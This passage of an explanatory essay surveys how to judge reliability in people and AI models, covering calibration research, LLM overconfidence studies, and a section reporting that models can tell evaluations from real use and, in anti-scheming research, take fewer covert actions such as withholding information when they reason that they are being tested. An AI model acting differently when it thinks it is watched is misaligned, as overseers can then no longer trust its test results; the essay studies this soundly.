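The linear relationship between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy in new ones doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found that it was much weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship, so that networks with higher accuracy in familiar conditions do worse in new ones. Larger datasets did not fix this and sometimes made it worse. A company that trains a system on years of clerks' decisions, including their mistakes, has some reason to worry about this.

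Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many robustness tests leave out the kind of change that would hurt a network that relies on shortcuts. If so, researchers may have seen the straight line so often partly because they chose mild changes.

In the Stanford project that CSET describes, most changes to the training improved only one measure of reliability. The researchers concluded from this that unmeasured qualities, including performance in the real world, may not improve when the measured ones do.

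### Why short exams work for people

Examiners draw broad conclusions about people from a few dozen questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a few orderly ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake.

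They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write f\* for the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. The same is true of a language model if its possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

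The number of questions a test needs depends on how many wrong interpretations are possible. Suppose a concept is tested on 20 examples, and people hold either the correct interpretation or one of three wrong ones. At most three well-chosen questions will expose all the wrong ones. But if the 20 examples can be marked yes or no in any combination, there are 2²⁰ interpretations, about a million, and three correct answers still leave 131,072 of them. Examiners can choose good questions because they once made their students' mistakes or have watched students make them, but nobody has shown that language models make the same ones.

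Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it, using seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted, to produce examples under set constraints, and to edit examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting. The models got about 28% of the judgements wrong, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. (The published figure for judgements is 55%, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%.) One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme.

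Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystone tests that required several correct judgements as well as the definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the experiment included no human participants. It also criticises the doubled error rates, but it wrongly halves all three, when Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for judgements. They give examples of errors that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them.

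The objection weakens the claim that models differ from people in this respect. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use one of these models, because a correct definition was poor evidence that the model would use the concept correctly either way. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

Some newer models still have such gaps. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. A model could answer the original correctly, rewrite it correctly and still choose the wrong option. Accuracy on the original questions did not explain how much the models differed on this and related tasks.

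*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could recognise a term in the wrong context but could not reliably judge definitions, and sometimes rejected correct ones. A model that writes good definitions may therefore still be a bad judge of them. A thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), describes a failure that an examiner used to human candidates would not think to test for, in which a model accepts "a person breathing" as plausible but not "a dentist breathing".

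### What people expect after seeing a few answers

When a manager tries the network on a few invoices, the results affect which invoices she gives it, so its operating conditions depend partly on the impression it makes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a better model can do worse in use for this reason. For example, two models might both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve hard calculus problems will probably trust it with easy ones and get wrong answers, while someone who uses the first only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

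To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's estimate for the other, so the researchers favoured pairs where estimates changed. They then trained a small language model to imitate the participants and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models.

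GPT-4's performance matched expectations best of all the models, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the user was willing to give a model any question they thought it had at least an even chance of answering correctly. When the user required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored 0.379, the worst of the models, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

The 99% score mostly reflects how doubtful people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 means that, on average, they would give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. That misplaced confidence is large, but about the same for all eight models. The ranking also relies on simulated expectations and 500 sampled pairs of questions. These results are only weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more, but stronger evidence that people can infer little from one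 correct answer about where any of these models will fail.

People seem to judge other people better than they judge language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research in which participants successfully predicted a person's performance on one task from that person's performance on another, but predicted a language model's performance poorly.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people assume whatever is hard for them is hard for an AI. They gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and the average person 67%, but the model's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though this expectation was about half as strong as it was for a person.

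Practice did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times and saw the outcome each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to choose the AI only for the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem. In a second group, where the AI was described as a "black box" without a name or other human traits, 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current systems.

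### When the model recognises the test

The network that relied on the stamp had, in effect, learned to tell archived invoices from new ones. Language models can learn similar distinctions. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

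If the best available program can separate two sets of inputs with an AUROC of 0.83, then in the worst case a network's failure rates on the two sets differ by at least 42 percentage points. Nothing suggests that any real model comes close to a gap that large, but test results from such transcripts could not rule it out.

A test result may not hold outside the test if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that some models do this. They studied covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from a user. Models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. A model could learn this pattern without any intention to deceive if its training rewarded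 careful behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results show only how it behaves when it detects one. More tests of the same kind will make the estimate of that behaviour more precise, but they won't provide evidence about how the model behaves in use. Making the tests more realistic helps, but the assessor can't easily know when they are realistic enough, because the model may respond to differences between testing and use that no person has noticed.

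For invoices, a company can avoid this problem fairly simply by letting the network decide on incoming bills as usual and having a clerk check a random sample of its decisions afterwards. No stamp or other mark can identify the sampled invoices when the network decides, because nobody has chosen them yet. The 3/p rule then applies to the period the sample comes from, and the company pays for any errors the network makes in the meantime. Gathering evidence this way would be irresponsible if a single failure could kill someone.

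## How well do people judge their own reliability?

Asking people how reliable they are is easier than testing them. A manager can ask her bookkeeper how good he is at his job, or how sure he is about a particular invoice. Psychologists have studied both kinds of answer for decades.

### Ratings of one's own ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with an outside measure, such as a test score or a supervisor's evaluation. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance jointly follow a bell curve, the person with the higher self-rating in a random pair is the better performer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance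 with actual performance*, found a similar correlation of 0.32.

The results in the 22 meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. The highest was for competence in a language, where learners get constant feedback and there is little room for argument about whether a word is right. The lowest was for nonverbal skills. People often judge from someone's face whether they are lying, but they rarely find out. Zell and Krizan also compared kinds of rating and kinds of task:

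| Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating of a specific ability: 0.28 | Rating of a general ability: 0.18 |
| Objective scoring: 0.30 | Another person's evaluation: 0.22 |
| Familiar task: 0.32 | Unfamiliar task: 0.26 |
| Simple task: 0.32 | Highly complex task: 0.20 |
| Rating after the task: 0.29 | Rating before the task: 0.27 |

The figures for familiarity and complexity come from only two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan did not test any of these differences formally. Errors in the outside measure may also explain some of the gaps. If supervisors judge bookkeepers badly, the correlation will be low even if the bookkeepers judge themselves perfectly. But in ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.27 to 0.35.

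Doing the task helps people judge themselves surprisingly little. One explanation Zell and Krizan offer is that people with a low opinion of themselves find a task harder than others who do equally well, so their experience seems to confirm what they already thought.

In a 2014 article from Iowa State University, Krizan advises having people rate themselves on very specific criteria, which leaves them less freedom to interpret the ability in their own way. A manager will probably learn more by asking "How many of your last 100 invoices needed correcting?" than "Are you careful?"

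The correlation between people's estimates of their errors and their actual errors does not measure bias. If every bookkeeper believed she made half as many errors as she did, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate would be wrong by a factor of two. Because it compares people, the correlation also doesn't show whether any one bookkeeper can tell her good decisions from her bad ones.

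### Confidence in single answers

Researchers study how well people judge their own reliability by asking them many questions and having them state how likely each answer is to be right. A typical question, from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed this research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found overconfidence in most tasks. It was worst when people had to give a range for an unknown number. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) found almost uniform overconfidence in eight experiments, even after warning participants that the tasks were difficult.

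Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp showed 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients to psychology students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists. They had to judge whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. In their first session, the students were right 70% of the time, but their confidence averaged 78%. On the easy profiles, however, participants were right 87% of the time and their confidence averaged only 83%. Their confidence varied too little with the difficulty of the profile. By 1981, according to a summary of the updated review in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), researchers had concluded that overconfidence increases with the difficulty of the task.

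The amount of overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions, which the experimenter chooses. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make good calibration impossible. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked students which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger. The students showed almost no overconfidence, though they were clearly overconfident on a conventional set of general-knowledge questions. A person's calibration, like a network's accuracy, depends on the operating conditions.

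### The weather forecasters

Weather forecasters judge their own reliability much better than most people do. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by confidence. Of those he considered almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those with normal probability and 78.7% of the doubtful ones. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City did worse in 1951, when their probabilities of rain were mostly too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet.

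In 1967 and 1968 the US Weather Bureau collected precipitation forecasts nationwide. For the period immediately after each forecast, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of only three percentage points. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters could also give reliable probabilities for temperatures.

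A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain soon learns whether it rained, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the Weather Bureau's good results partly to years of experience with probabilities. Feedback is a plausible cause of those results, but forecasters also differ from students in their training and in what they predict, so comparing the two groups can't show that feedback is responsible.

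Experiments with feedback provide more direct evidence. In 1958 Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed 14 of them their calibration after each of five sessions. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell by 48%, while it grew by 36% in a control group of six. But the skill may not transfer to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

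Besides training people, feedback lets them revise later judgements that depend on the same uncertainty. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical argument that someone with coherent beliefs should expect to be calibrated if she learns each outcome before making the next judgement. Without such feedback, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose the bookkeeper is 90% sure that she understands a new tax rule, and 100 invoices depend on it. She will give each invoice 90% and get either all or none right. Her 90% may have been sensible, but her record will look badly calibrated either way. If someone checks the first invoice and tells her the result, she can revise her confidence in the other 99.

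Good calibration can also go with weak discrimination, the ability to rank likely successes above likely failures. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found American rain forecasts relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination. By contrast, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia but were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted it.

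An outsider can correct errors like the doctors' without knowing how they think. If half the patients to whom a doctor gives an 80% chance of pneumonia turn out to have it, the clinic can read her "80%" as 50%. The clinic needs records of enough similar patients, and the correction becomes obsolete if she changes how she estimates probabilities. No such correction can improve discrimination, because patients to whom she gave the same probability still share one afterward.

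### When to trust an expert

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often succeeds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and that the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

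Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, because infection has early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. A stock trader fails the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so practice cannot help much. The regularity need not be perfect, since a poker player can learn to make good bets and still lose many of them.

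Feedback can mislead as well. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

The conditions apply to tasks, not professions. Auditors may be expert at judging accounts receivable and much less good at noticing signs of fraud. The bookkeeper may deserve trust on payment dates, because suppliers complain when she gets them wrong, but not on forged invoices, because a forger has no reason to report her mistake.

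Neither condition concerns how sure the expert feels. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is, so several weak clues that repeat one another can make someone very confident.

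In Klein's experience, however, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer for their errors. A manager could take their confidence more seriously, but only after independently confirming that they work under these conditions.

### Do the two conditions amount to a theory?

An assessor can apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions without knowing how a nurse's brain works. She can also use them to predict failures that nobody has observed yet. If a new business forecasts wars 20 years ahead, she can expect the forecasts to be poor before the first one comes due. In that sense the conditions are a coarse theory of failure modes that describes behaviour rather than mechanism. The assessor can't use them to work out a nurse's error rate or to predict which infant the nurse will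 misjudge.

It may also be hard to tell whether an environment is regular without looking at experts' success in it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer from this that such events are too complex to forecast. If an assessor can judge regularity only by counting experts' successes, the regularity condition adds little to a test record. Sometimes there is separate evidence of regularity, such as a simple statistical formula that predicts the outcomes better than chance.

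A more serious problem is that the conditions are harder to apply when the learner is not human. The network that relied on the clerks' stamps had thousands of examples with the right answers attached, and its cue was perfectly valid in the archive. Strictly speaking, it had never practised on new invoices, which it was meant to handle. But comparing each invoice with its purchase order would have worked on both archived and new invoices, so the company could not have known that the practice was inadequate without knowing which cue the network had learned. The company can usually make a good guess about which cue a human bookkeeper has learned. The conditions help us judge people partly because we already know a lot about how people learn.

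### Knowing why

People can evidently judge well without being able to explain well how they do it. The nurses could not at first describe how they recognised an infection. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

People who do offer an account may be inventing it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we have little or no direct access to the causes of our judgements. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker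 would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches, and this failure to notice is called choice blindness. Some justified their "choice" by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

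Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts that people can reliably judge even what they are experiencing right now. People who look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side can't identify it until it is almost in front of them, yet many think they see a wide area clearly all at once. People also disagree about whether a thought has any feel of its own beyond images and inner speech, and Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that some are mistaken than that their minds differ so much.

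Critics have challenged some of this evidence. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggest that the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the one before. If so, a shopper who said she chose for quality may have given her immediate reason correctly, while position affected only the order in which she looked. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the switches. But the interviews may only have improved their memory of which face they chose, and remembering that is different from knowing what caused the choice.

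### Knowing whether

People can be wrong about why they made a decision and still have a good sense of whether it was a mistake. They do seem to have this sense on simple tasks. Patrick Rabbitt showed in the 1960s that people who respond to signals by pressing keys can correct many of their errors almost at once, without anyone pointing them out. In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, Fleming, Weil and colleagues (2010) had people make difficult visual judgements and rate their confidence in each one. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time, so differences in skill could not explain differences in self-knowledge. Participants were generally more confident when they were right, but some were much better than others at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

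Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) contrasted memory researchers, who regarded people's ability to monitor their own memories as important and perhaps indispensable, with decision researchers, who emphasised how inaccurate confidence is. Both views can be right, because people can be more confident about what they know than about what they don't and still be overconfident overall.

Even on simple tasks, people who appear well calibrated on average can misjudge their reliability on individual items. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1960 experiment in which five listeners identified words through noise and rated their confidence, after 12 practice tests in which they scored their own calibration. They appeared well calibrated on average, but they were overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the easier ones.

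People probably notice slips more easily than misunderstandings. A bookkeeper who types 91 instead of 19 knows which number she meant to type, so she can compare the result with it. If she misunderstands a tax rule, her entries match what she intended, and nothing seems wrong. Kahneman and Klein similarly argue that no inner sign distinguishes a correct intuition from a faulty one. Self-monitoring should therefore catch many random errors and miss many systematic ones.

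### Checking a faculty with itself

Suppose someone tests her eyesight by listing the times she seemed to see a tree and whether there was one. Her record is perfect, but she knows there was a tree only because she looked. The philosopher William Alston called this problem epistemic circularity in a 1986 paper of that name. She has to rely on her eyesight to accept her premises, even though "my eyesight is reliable" isn't one of them, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument. If she uses touch, memory or reasoning instead, she can raise the same question about those.

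Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with such a record:

odds of reliability after the record = odds before × P(record if reliable) / P(record if unreliable)

If a faculty is checked only against its own outputs, it will pass with probability 1 whether or not it is reliable, so passing doesn't change the odds that it is reliable. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without ever checking it. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After a year she has counted many successes but still has no evidence about whether the gauge is reliable.

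Alston thought that a circular argument for a faculty's reliability can still justify its conclusion if the faculty is reliable, since the premises are then justified. But he recognised that a crystal-ball gazer could use her ball to confirm that the ball is reliable in the same way. If the ball is unreliable, her argument fails, but she cannot discover that from the argument.

Thomas Reid, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher, objected to sceptics who trust reason but doubt the senses. He argued that both faculties come from the same source, so it is arbitrary to accept one and reject the other. This is a good reply to those sceptics, but it gives no evidence that either faculty is reliable.

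Comparing faculties gives some evidence of their reliability. If sight and touch each identify which of ten objects is on a table, and one of them is only guessing, they will agree about one time in ten. Five agreements in a row would happen by luck once in 100,000 tries. They are much more likely if both senses are reliable, so by Bayes' rule they lower the odds that one is guessing. The comparison still relies on memory and reasoning, and it can't exclude an error that sight and touch share.

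Alston's final argument for relying on perception and memory was practical. We cannot stop forming beliefs in these ways, and it is reasonable to continue with such established practices unless they lead to large and persistent contradictions. Alston did not claim that this proves them reliable.

None of these answers validates all our faculties at once without assuming some of them. An auditor does not need that. She takes her own eyesight and the bank's records for granted and uses them to check the bookkeeper's judgement. People can check a neural network's decisions on invoices in the same way. The circularity becomes a practical problem when the only available check shares the fault in question, as when a network has learned the clerks' mistakes and the company marks the network's answers against the clerks' decisions.

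### What people use when they judge themselves well

People who judge themselves well rely heavily on outside information. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012) names comparison with others as the most important source of people's estimates of their abilities. Other sources include experience with similar tasks and results on objective tests. Comparison can mislead a bookkeeper whose colleagues are all unusually good or bad, but it still gives her something to measure herself against.

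Remembered errors can show people which specific parts of their work to check. Someone who has twice entered Swiss francs as euros can double-check every Swiss invoice without knowing why she makes the mistake. But memories fade, and Zell and Krizan note that people like to remember their performance favourably, so a written list of corrections would serve her better.

She can also allow for her own condition, leaving a difficult invoice until morning because she feels tired. But feeling tired is only a partial guide to how impaired she is. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen et al., 2003) reports on people who were limited to four or six hours of sleep a night for two weeks. Their lapses of attention kept increasing, while how sleepy they said they felt rose at first and then hardly changed. Someone in that state would judge her alertness better from the hours she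 has slept than from how she feels.

Other people can notice what a bookkeeper misses, since people recognise biases in others more readily than in themselves, but they have to be willing to say so. Zell and Krizan point out that people praise others generously, and that those who are praised tend to take it as a measure of their ability. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, Klein's method for drawing out criticism within a team. The members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down reasons why. The bookkeeper also has to be told about her mistakes, because a colleague who corrects them without telling her improves the accounts but doesn't help her estimate her own error rate.

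## Can a neural network report its own reliability?

A bookkeeper can estimate her own error rate better if someone tells her about her mistakes. Most neural networks can't learn this way in use, because their weights stop changing when training ends. They can still give a confidence figure with every decision, and a company could use these figures to decide which invoices a clerk should recheck.

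### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question with answers A to D, an assessor can read off the probabilities of the four letters and divide each by their sum. Suppose A gets 0.6, B gets 0.15, C and D get almost nothing, and the rest goes to tokens that aren't answers. The model's confidence in A is then 0.6/0.75, or 80%.

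The probability a model gives its answer is a less useful measure of reliability when the answer is longer. "Due on 4 May" and "payment by 4 May" mean the same, but the model splits the probability between them, so the figure measures how likely a wording is rather than how likely the answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem. If a model writes out its reasoning and concludes that the answer must be C, it then gives C a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

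An assessor can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even with a model that runs on someone else's servers. The model produces "90%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the number to agree with the token probabilities. Models also tend to round, as people do. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on one task. The six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91.4% of the time, and the five trained to reason at length did so 61.1% of the time.

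Someone with access to the network's file can instead train a predictor on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. He runs the network on a few thousand questions with known answers, records the activations h for each, and fits a formula such as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

An engineer can fit a predictor to a network's activations, choosing its weights and constant so that its output is high for questions the network got right and low for the others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that activations carry signals about accuracy. But the predictor is itself a small learned system, and it may fail on inputs unlike those used to fit it.

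A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely as indicators of its reliability. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated a confidence above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong, while token probabilities above 80% were more common for right answers. Michael and colleagues found that stated percentages were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in three models, but those models had written out their reasoning first, which distorts the token probabilities. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting findings to the variety of methods used.

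### Calibrated and still no help

Researchers call the weighted average gap between confidence and success the expected calibration error (ECE). If bin m contains n_m of N decisions, with average confidence conf_m and a share acc_m correct, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

and 0 is perfect. Because this ignores the direction of the error, researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share correct. To measure discrimination, they compare every success with every failure:

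AUROC = (pairs where the success has higher confidence + half the ties) / (successes × failures)

Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks and succeed at six.

| Confidence figures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% on five tasks (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six successes, 85% on the four failures | 0.37 | 1 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a clerk decide what to recheck. The most overconfident model would help her most, once she had used a sample of checked results to set the threshold for rechecking.

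### Estimates before the attempt

A manager deciding what to delegate to a model wants to know how likely it is to succeed before it starts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict this on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task, warning that failure would be "a very costly mistake", and separately had it try. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task while estimating its chances.

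Every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the study found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. Most Claude models were also worse at making the distinction than several models from the other two families.

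To see whether models learn from their own failures, Barkan and colleagues offered each one 512 sequences of nine contracts. A contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chances and accepted or declined, and if it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. Everything stayed in the text it was working from, and the instructions told it to keep past failures in mind. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that none had, and arranged them in every possible order of solvable and unsolvable. Half the contracts were therefore unsolvable, and the average profit per contract was

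½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract makes nothing, while one that predicts its results perfectly makes 50 cents per contract. A model with imperfect predictions can earn more just by accepting fewer contracts. If it accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 81% of the unsolvable ones, it makes 7 cents per contract. If it accepts 65% and 35% instead, it makes 15 cents, although its AUROC can be about 0.71 in both cases.

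Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them and its profits had risen, but it was no better at distinguishing the contracts it could complete from those it could not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and made almost nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, did worse than all the Sonnets. At the end, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, even though half the contracts in its record had been too hard for it.

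The stated percentages predicted the models' decisions. Each model almost always accepted contracts above a certain estimate and declined those below it. The models were also averse to risk, so a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more contracts. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but worse than they could have been because the estimates were too high.

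The models' learning was also temporary because it depended on the record of earlier contracts in the prompt. In a new conversation without that record, they would be as overconfident as before. A company that wants to use this kind of learning has to keep the list of corrections itself and include it in each new conversation.

### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better as they work on a problem. They gave ten models the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified (one dropped out for technical reasons). Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventual success.

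All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten had significantly better discrimination between solved and failed tasks after the work than at the first step. The Sonnets' discrimination rose early because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then fell as their confidence slowly grew on tasks they failed too. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

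Some of this overconfidence may come from the test, because the checks in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct solutions. Those mistaken rejections can't explain why confidence also rose on tasks the models actually failed.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. A fresh copy of the model that did the work made each estimate. Before the attempt, one copy could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Afterwards, another copy reviewed the proposed code change (the patch). In a variant of this review, the copy was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

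| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Discrimination tended to be better before the attempt than after it, even though the later reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95% interval for discrimination ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, the model named a specific technical risk before the attempt and estimated a 45% chance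 of success. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

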